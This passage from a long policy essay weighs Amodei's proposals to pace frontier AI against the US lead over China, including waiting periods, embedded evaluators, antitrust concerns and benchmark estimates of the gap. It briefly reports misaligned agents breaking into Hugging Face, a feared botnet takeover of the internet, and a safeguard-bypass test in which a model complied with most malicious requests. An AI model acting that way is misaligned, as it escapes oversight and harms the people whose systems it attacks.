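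Anthropic offers some evidence that a long lead is possible, citing an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also gives reasons to think that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of thirteen leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. In a US government test using a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support keeping American models ahead, but they don't show that American developers would use a longer lead to be careful.

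The paper gives some grounds for doubt. Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for exporting American AI, but its main requests include no domestic safety rule. In the good future the paper describes, the American lead is still growing in 2028. Anthropic says the lead would give democracies breathing room to set rules and norms, but if they used much of that room to slow down, the lead would probably stop growing.

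Amodei asked for the missing rules a month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that Anthropic had backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois while the risks were too uncertain to justify anything stricter. Since then, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how well a model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. He now wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to undergo outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model's release only on those four grounds. OpenAI's scheme of March 2025, by contrast, had been voluntary.

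The same essay revives the entente, a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. Amodei hoped that the whole world would eventually join. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls this Cold War logic applied to AI. Amodei also rejected treating AI as trade policy aimed at spreading American technology around the world, although Anthropic had endorsed American AI exports in May.

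Amodei discusses regulation at the start of the essay and geopolitics at the end. He argues that allies would make safety rules more effective and less burdensome by coordinating them, but he doesn't estimate how much of the lead his aviation-style regime would use up. He came back to that problem in September.

### Three steps for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

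He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Current models are far more informative, and he thinks that an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He doesn't mean halting training. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps:

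1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, for example from the testing organisation METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Frontier developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
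3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators at once and called on governments to require them at other companies. The company already published risk reports hundreds of pages long, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, welcomes the line as an admission that a long report isn't necessarily complete. The evaluators also matter for the agreement among companies, because no developer will slow down for long if it has only a competitor's word that the competitor is slowing down too.

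That agreement raises an antitrust problem, because competitors who jointly limit how fast they improve their products closely resemble a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". His claim about commercial advantage is the stronger one, because an equal delay for every American developer preserves the gaps between them but shortens the national lead. Preserving the national lead would require China to slow down too, by agreement or for lack of chips.

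### How far the lead allows democracies to slow

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, explains Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei expects those projects to run the alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent. Even if they escaped those risks, he writes, China would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

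He wants chip controls and slower development together because the controls make the lead last longer while American developers slow down. Suppose the national lead is eight months and both countries normally make a month's progress every month. If American developers drop to half speed, the gap closes by half a month each month, so the lead lasts sixteen months and they put off eight months' worth of progress. Now suppose that chip controls also hold Chinese developers to three-quarters of their normal speed. The gap then closes by only a quarter of a month each month, so the lead lasts thirty-two months. That doubles the time available for safety work and lets the Americans put off sixteen months' worth of progress.

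The real limit could be looser, because the arithmetic assumes that Chinese developers advance independently. Anthropic itself attributed their closeness to the American frontier partly to distillation and to their use of American models in research. If that is right, a slower American frontier would leave them less to copy, and the lead would shrink more slowly than in the example.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) doubts that months are the right measure. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The United States could therefore use some of its lead for safety and security and still match China's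 pace with a fraction of its chips. A few months' lead in research also matters little if China can steal a finished model, and American laboratories could use slower development to improve their security. Parrack's conclusion depends on export controls holding and on computing power continuing to speed up research, but it suggests that Amodei may have set the limit too tight.

Bauschard accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country can lead in model benchmarks and trail in robotics, manufacturing or energy, and a better model doesn't produce drones without factories and supply chains. He also finds the essay contradictory, because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes, when discussing China, that it will obey whichever government owns it. If the stronger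 system might obey nobody, building it first is less valuable. This weakens the case for racing more than the case for keeping a lead, since a country that fears losing control of its systems will want time to work on them.

Anthropic argued in May that talks go best when the United States is well ahead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports a complaint from Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology policy commentator, that Amodei wants China's cooperation while restricting its chips and trying to widen the American lead. A lead does give the stronger side something to bargain with, but an agreement under which everyone slowed equally would keep China in second place. Beijing would need some other reason to sign it, such as its own fear of losing control of AI.

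### The November principles

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the sequel, sets out its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
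- The government or licensed outsiders would test and audit models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access.
- Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- The law would block training or deployment above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

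Amodei suggested an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version on its own as an experiment. It can still use a new frontier model for safety and security work during those two weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if humans lost control of AI after six more generations of models, the voluntary wait would delay that by 84 days at most. He thinks a company that believes it may be on course to destroy the world should delay regardless of what its competitors do.

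The same calculation for the proposed law gives 360 to 540 days, or about twelve to eighteen months. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. The delay would be shorter than the total wait, because developers could keep improving models by other means while they waited. Still, a waiting period repeated over many generations could use up the whole lead unless chip controls also slowed China or China accepted a similar rule. Häggström calls the 14-day offer far too small, but Amodei's own limit would sooner or later rule out a much longer one unless one of those two conditions held.

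In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei answers the objection about China by pointing to other ways of restraining it and arguing that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei also backs three bills to tighten chip controls. In 2025 he was willing to let a federal transparency standard preempt state laws, but he now wants federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas.

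### Where company and country still merge

Amodei also has an argument for Anthropic's own lead that doesn't depend on China, which he calls the "Race to the Top". A company that adopts a good safety practice attracts employees and customers, and its competitors copy the practice to keep up. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits to "a real tension", because the strategy works better for the company in front, but being in front also speeds up the whole field.

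The admission weakens the case for a company lead on his own terms. If Anthropic's success makes its American competitors move faster, the national lead may grow, but AI also reaches dangerous capabilities sooner, which leaves less of the time he wants to use for alignment. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz makes the same point, and thinks Anthropic's safety standards are too low to justify the extra speed.

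Elsewhere in the sequel, Amodei distinguishes a company's lead from the national lead more carefully than Zuckerberg did. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mostly to improve security and alignment. He called this delay very substantial given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he gave the lead over China as a separate figure. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the passage. Six weeks is half of a three-month company lead but only an eighth to a quarter of a national lead of six to twelve months. If another American developer is level with Anthropic and doesn't pause, the national lead doesn't shrink.

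The September essay is less careful where Amodei explains why Anthropic exists. He writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless, so "we" sought a middle way. "We" here means Anthropic, but the danger he describes would arise only if the democracies as a whole stopped building. If Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI and Google would still have been ahead of China. Anthropic made this point itself when it explained that one laboratory shouldn't pause alone because a pause "would change who the front-runner is". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes 2026) repeats the remark from another newsletter. The remark is a reasonable argument against expecting much from a solitary pause, but it also implies that the democracies' lead doesn't depend on Anthropic staying in the race.

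Anthropic's interests and America's also overlap in the campaign against distillation. Anthropic calls large-scale distillation by Chinese companies industrial espionage against a technology critical to American security. Distillation narrows the national lead, and it also produces low-priced competitors to Anthropic's products. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, pointed out in Stan's report that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Still, Anthropic's requests are fairly consistent with protecting the national lead. It wants American developers to share information about these attacks with one another and with the government, which would protect its domestic competitors too.

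Liu Shaoshan, another Chinese researcher in the report, said that merging the two can turn an AI company from an ordinary business into "strategic infrastructure" once people believe that AI will settle national security and the future of civilisation. Amodei partly resists this. In June he wrote that AI would become too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and that companies needed stronger checks than usual. His example was Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. But the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, so it can't replace a regulator.

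### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei proposed to regulate the speed of a race his own company was winning. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere and right about the dangers of commercial competition, but thinks every proposal benefits Anthropic and that Amodei would revise any that hindered the company. Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so competitors would bear most of the cost of catching up. Karpf also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone selling Anthropic shares to the public.

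Karpf's best argument concerns the embedded evaluators, which Amodei had compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors have influence because the law requires them and the government can impose heavy penalties. Evaluators whom Anthropic admits voluntarily have neither advantage, and if Anthropic's staff earn several times as much as the evaluators, the evaluators may well apply for jobs there. Karpf thinks the arrangement would look more like Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he proposes making AI companies liable for what their products do, including hacking websites, and strictly enforcing that liability. Companies would then slow down to avoid ruinous fines.

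Amodei expected to be accused of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation for its own benefit. In September he answered mostly by citing Anthropic's record, writing that the company had supported regulation despite such accusations and had tried to put prudence ahead of profit. In the sequel he added that Anthropic had often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. These statements about motive won't persuade anyone who already doubts him.

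The content of his proposals is a better answer. A company trying to capture its regulator would usually want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and protects it from lawsuits. Amodei opposes broad preemption, and he wrote in November that complying with an AI law should not shield a company from liability. He accepts liability as a complement to regulation, which puts him closer to Karpf's position than the September essay suggested. He has asked for binding rules since June, and his November outline would make the embedded evaluators a legal requirement. The law's waiting period would be more than four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted.

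None of this removes the advantage Karpf identified. A waiting period of the same length for every developer leaves them in roughly the same order, which benefits the leader. A capability threshold helps the leader less, since the others catch up while it waits. But Amodei would let a developer past the threshold once its safety and security had improved enough, and Anthropic has invested heavily in both. How much the rule favoured Anthropic would depend largely on who decided what counts as enough. Karpf has good reason to want a government with real penalties to decide that. That government would still have to consider the lead over China, since fines and lawsuits strict enough to change companies' behaviour would also slow American developers.

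## Writing the argument out step by step

Executives who cite China against a domestic rule rarely set out all of their reasoning. To get from the democracies' lead to the rejection of a rule, the merged argument needs four premises:

1. The national lead matters for security.
2. The national lead depends on how fast the speaker's company moves.
3. The proposed rule would slow that company.
4. The slowing would cost more security than the rule provides.

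The conclusion is that the government should reject the rule.

Altman, Lehane and Zuckerberg wrote mainly about the value of the lead and how law slows developers down. They said much less about what happens to the country's lead when one company slows and its American competitors don't, or about how a rule might improve security.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A rule may have benefits other than security, such as protecting consumers from fraud, which the premises leave out. The government could also pass the rule and offset the delay, for instance by tightening chip controls, or write a version that delays developers less. The premises count against one rule, so a speaker who uses them against regulation in general needs further arguments.

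### Evidence for the premises

To show that the lead matters, a speaker needs cases in which having a capability first changes what an army or an intelligence agency can do. Anthropic argues, for example, that if a Chinese developer had reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had first access to such a model's hacking abilities. For claims like this, Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead covers, how large it is and how long it lasts.

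Researchers can partly check whether a rule slows a company by comparing training and release dates before and after a similar law, and by counting the staff and computing power that go into compliance. Companies' behaviour is also evidence. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315, which requires safety reports from AI laboratories. Neither would likely have done so if it had expected the bill to delay it by months, although both may also have wanted the large states to settle on one standard.

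Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the testing in bills of this kind would cost about a thousandth as much as training a frontier model. People at AI laboratories told the blog that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of about 1% of training costs. These estimates are useful, but the premise is about time, and a company can't always make up for a delay by spending more.

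China's own AI rules may slow its companies, but the present gap between the two countries already reflects those rules, so they don't cancel the effect of a new American rule. Abiri points out that since July 2023 China has required security assessments and content reviews before developers deploy generative AI, and that some analysts there fear the rules slow Chinese companies more than Western ones.

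Weighing the security lost against the security gained is harder, because they need a common measure. It means comparing how much a shorter lead raises the chance of a dangerous Chinese advantage with how much the rule raises the chance that someone catches a dangerous model or prevents a theft. Some rules also protect the lead. SB 53, for example, makes large developers report how they secure unreleased models. According to Astral Codex Ten, it is too early to say whether safety rules slow the United States relative to China at all. Parrack adds that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If a rule prevented some of these failures, developers would get back part of the time they spent complying with it.

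### The national lead as a difference

That leaves the premise that the national lead depends on the speaker's company. The national lead is a difference between two developers' positions, each stated here as months behind the frontier:

*national lead = months the best Chinese developer is behind − months the best American developer is behind*

Only two developers enter into the formula at any one time, and which two they are can change.

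In an invented example, American developer X is at the frontier, its American rivals Y and Z are two and four months behind, and the best Chinese developer is eight months behind. X's company lead is therefore two months, and the national lead is eight. The table compares three policies and measures every developer's position from where the frontier would have been without any of the policies.

| Policy | X | Y | Z | Best Chinese developer | National lead |
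|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 months |
| Slow X alone by 3 months | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 months |
| Slow X, Y and Z by 1 month each | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 months |
| Slow the Chinese developer by 2 months with a chip control | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 10 months |

In the second row, X loses three months but the country loses only two, because Y becomes the country's leading company. As long as Y carries on as before, the country can't lose more from a burden on X alone than X's company lead.

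A one-month delay for all three shortens the national lead by the full month and leaves X's lead over Y unchanged. If the delay were three months, the national lead would fall to five months, which is worse for the country than slowing X alone by three. An executive who cared only about X's place in the market would still prefer delaying everyone to slowing X alone.

The same arithmetic applies to the Chinese side. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts America's three leading frontier developers with a changing group of dozens in China. If a second Chinese developer were nine months behind in the example, sanctions that slowed only the best one by two months would raise the national lead to nine months, not ten. To add the full two months to the lead, a policy has to slow the whole Chinese industry, as chip controls do.

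A policy can burden one company, every American developer or the rival country, and the merged argument blurs these differences. Breaking up Facebook would have burdened one company. A state law on frontier models usually burdens several, while a capability threshold first affects whichever company is ahead. The three bills Amodei backs, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, target China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

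The burdens can also differ greatly in size. Astral Codex Ten assumes that America has about ten times China's computing power and calculates that safety rules using 2% of training resources would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 to one. It also cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in which selling China advanced chips would cut the advantage to about two to one. A government can also combine policies. In the invented example, a rule that slowed all three American developers by one month and a chip control that slowed the Chinese developer by two months would leave the national lead at nine months, one month longer than at the start.

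People who plan for AI risk already distinguish the two leads. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes one plan in which the US government secures one to three years of lead time for safety work, and another in which the leading company can use only its own lead of two to nine months.

### When a company's lead is the country's lead

The merged argument is sound if X is far ahead of its compatriots. If Y were instead seven months behind X and Z nine, a three-month delay to X would shorten the country's lead by the full three months. If X closed, the national lead would shrink from eight months to one, and if Y were also nine months behind, X's closure would put China ahead. X's executives could then reasonably tell a legislator that, for now, the company's lead was the country's.

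OpenAI may once have held that position, but it didn't keep it. Three months after Altman's op-ed, the annual *State of AI* report by the investor Nathan Benaich found that OpenAI's lead over other laboratories had largely eroded. According to Fortune (2024), models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta had matched or narrowly passed OpenAI's.

The leading American companies were still close together in the autumn of 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at 169 and Google's at 166. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so Google's three-point gap amounted to roughly two and a half months of progress. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's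 Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which put it about four months of progress ahead of the previous best. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within just over a week.

Customers also switch models quickly. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites 2025 data from the coding tool Cursor in which the most-used model changed nearly every month. The most-used model isn't necessarily the most capable, but these figures don't look like those of a country that depends on one supplier.

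A general score can hide a larger lead in one dangerous capability. In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a multi-step cyberattack simulation built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that recent gains were not limited to one family of models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the simulated network had no active defences. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the simulation in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. For a capability like this one, slowing the leading company might slow its country for a time.

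But the effect of slowing down depends on whether the company delays release or training. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months for safety reasons. A company that delays a public release still has the model, and can lend it to the government or use it to find vulnerabilities in American software. The national lead in security may not shrink at all, even if the company loses sales. A delay to training is more serious, because nobody has the model in the meantime.

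Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run is a delay of that kind, and it could test how much the country depends on one company. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. But outsiders can't easily tell how much these changes slow the company. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of initial training and would have spent the time refining those models anyway.

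A military that depends on one developer may be unable to switch quickly. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an article in The Cairo Review, says that Anthropic had built Claude into government and classified systems. Suppose the armed forces in the invented example can use only X's models. When X slows by three months, their lead falls to five months, and it recovers to six only when they can use Y's models. Until then, their lead does depend on how fast X moves.

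Anthropic's case also shows a problem with using this as a reason to exempt a supplier from rules. The company had ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon reportedly objected. Whoever was right, a military with one supplier is exposed to that supplier's refusals, failures and delays. Approving a second supplier would reduce all three risks, while relaxing a safety rule would at best reduce the delays.

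**AI that speeds its own development.** If a company's best model helps build the next one, a small lead could grow into a large one. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier. When progress is faster, a lead of the same number of months means a larger gap in capability. A developer eight months ahead is about two and a half times as capable as its rival if capability, on some scale, doubles every six months, and more than six times as capable if it doubles every three.

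This is a good reason to take a delay seriously, but it makes X's lead the democracies' lead only if X pulls away from Y as well as from China. Several American companies seem to be speeding up together. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei announced the postponement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. America's advantage in computing power also speeds up its research. Bogaart and colleagues found that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Several American companies share that advantage, and most of it would remain if any one of them slowed down.

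Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that self-improvement would give anyone a lasting lead. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, and they think followers would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. They wrote in May, before the acceleration that Amodei described in September. Their expectation of diminishing returns therefore looks less secure now, but their point about followers doesn't depend on it.

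### Discoveries that spread

Y may also rely on X's discoveries. Arbel and Tokson recount how OpenAI overtook Google using the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. If Google had been slower to find it, OpenAI would probably have been slower too. In cases like this, the table's assumption that Y carries on as before when X slows down is wrong.

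Suppose that a three-month delay to X also delays Y by one month, because Y has less to learn from. Both are then three months behind where the frontier would have been, and the national lead falls from eight months to five. The country loses as much as X does, so the merged argument holds. But if the Chinese developer learns from X as much as Y does, it also loses a month and ends up nine months behind that frontier. The national lead is then six months, the same as when no developer learned from another. If the Chinese developer relies on X more than Y does, the country loses less than two months of its lead.

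The argument therefore needs discoveries to spread faster at home than abroad. They probably do to some extent, since engineers move between American companies more easily than to Chinese ones. But discoveries also reach China quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Arbel and Tokson argue that the release was enough to show competitors that the approach would work. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after o1.

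Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, lets followers copy some of the leader's capabilities. Anthropic documented campaigns by three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, that drew more than 16 million exchanges from its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead often speeds competitors up. This weakens the case for a faster leader but doesn't refute it, because a follower that takes four months to copy each advance is still behind during that time.

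Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads rest on factories, capital and skills that engineers learn on the job, while advances in AI spread through papers, public access to models and hiring. Chips are harder to copy than the models that run on them, which is another reason restricting China's chip supply may protect the national lead better than faster progress at any one American company.

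The newsletter post *America First* suggests that American developers could slow down together and keep their lead, because followers abroad would have less to copy. In the invented example, a one-month delay for all three Americans would leave the national lead at eight months if it also delayed the Chinese developer by a month. The post calls the idea speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on American progress. A low figure would mean that slowing all the American developers would shorten the national lead by nearly the full delay. A low figure would also strengthen the merged argument, provided that American companies still learned from one another. Anthropic's campaign against distillation, if it worked, would lower the figure.

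A speaker who can't show that any of these conditions holds can still argue, as Lehane did, that the rule would slow every American developer and no Chinese one. That argument needs an estimate of the delay in months, and it doesn't justify treating the speaker's company better than its American competitors.

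## Estimating how much of the lead a rule would cost

To estimate how much of the national lead a rule would use up, a reader needs to know how long the lead is and how long the rule would delay American developers. Executives who cite China usually give a rough figure for the lead, or none, and rarely estimate the delay. Outsiders can estimate both, though with wide margins of error.

### How far behind Chinese models are

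The best-documented figure comes from the US Commerce Department's testing office for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. Its staff compared V4 Pro with three American models on nine benchmarks, which covered cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They combined the results with a method from exam research that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. Here the models are the students. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

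*p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

The analysts estimate the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures, then compare the Chinese model's ability with that of earlier American models. V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the office's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. With that gap, V4 Pro would solve only about 7% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 has a 50% chance of solving.

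DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. Most of the disagreement with CAISI's estimate comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on every mathematics test, close to GPT-5.5. But it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, and 32% to 71% on hacking puzzles. CAISI works for a government that wants America to be ahead, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were private, so developers could not easily have trained on them. Its estimate is also close to Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

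The gap seems to have narrowed after that. In July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, to be about as capable overall as an American model released six months before it, in December, and as good at hacking as one released four months before it, in February. Then on 16 July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking of front-end coding, the programming of the parts of a website that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates of six to twelve months. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, thought the gap had fallen to perhaps three to five months. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes the lowest estimate, from Ryan Fedasiuk of the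 American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who thought it was something like weeks.

An estimate of the lead in weeks assumes that models with similar benchmark scores are similarly capable. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, notes that K3 appeared seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but argues that similar scores don't settle whether Chinese models have caught up. Government tests of hacking ability a week after K3's release support that caution. On average, K3 got to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), while the best American models got to step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models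 turned about half of them into attacks that could run any code on the target, and K3 turned none. These results were preliminary, and the testers didn't convert them into a lead in months.

Other researchers did so for hacking ability, which matters more to security than front-end coding does. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The strongest *open-weight* models, whose files anyone can download and run, were Chinese in 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave that figure for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. A study by Anthropic's researchers, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), suggested a somewhat shorter lag. It reported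 that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own, an ability that Anthropic had first announced in Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has a reason to stress the danger of GLM-5.3, though less reason to understate its own lead.

Some widely reported figures are percentages, which are hard to convert to months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the performance gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. By October it was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a newspaper owned by the Chinese state. A percentage gap shrinks when both sides get close to full marks, as they did on CAISI's mathematics tests, even if the follower remains as many months behind. Index points are better but don't convert exactly to months either.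 Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. At 15 points a year, gaining eight points would take more than six months.

The newest figure, from December, is in EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), which reports that Moonshot's latest model matched an American one within 93 days on one index but was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on another. The American model may not have been the best at the time, so three months is probably near the low end. Most estimates from the second half of 2026 are between three and seven months. Adding CAISI's spring figure gives a working range of three to eight months, and anyone who relies on a lead outside that range should explain why. The lead could also grow again, perhaps to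 the nine months in Ahmed's report.

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. If American developers hold back finished models for longer than Chinese developers do, as Anthropic did with Mythos, their lead in development is larger than their lead in released products.

### Computing power and deployment

A country can also lead in computing power or in putting AI to use. America's roughly tenfold lead in computing power is much larger than its lead in models, and Astral Codex Ten expects it to grow. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that in one year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, so official figures for China's computing power may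 be too low.

America has ten times as much computing power as China, but this has evidently given it only a few months' lead in models. Chinese developers must make up some of the difference through efficiency and copying, and some of America's chips serve customers instead of training new models. A rule that slightly reduced American computing power would therefore do little to shrink the lead, since the lead depends so loosely on computing power.

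China may well be ahead in deployment. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which the country accepts being one or two years behind in models while it builds up its chip industry and puts AI into factories, robots, drones and weapons faster than America does. This fits the Chinese State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Low prices also help. Flanders-China, citing the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that K3 cost an average of $0.95 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5, though GPT-5.6 Sol cost only slightly more than K3, at $1.06.

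A legal duty on training frontier models therefore affects the part of the contest where America is ahead, while duties on hospitals, schools and small businesses that use AI affect adoption, where America may already be behind.

### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, which is a plan for testing models for catastrophic risks and dealing with the results. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they must not punish whistleblowers.

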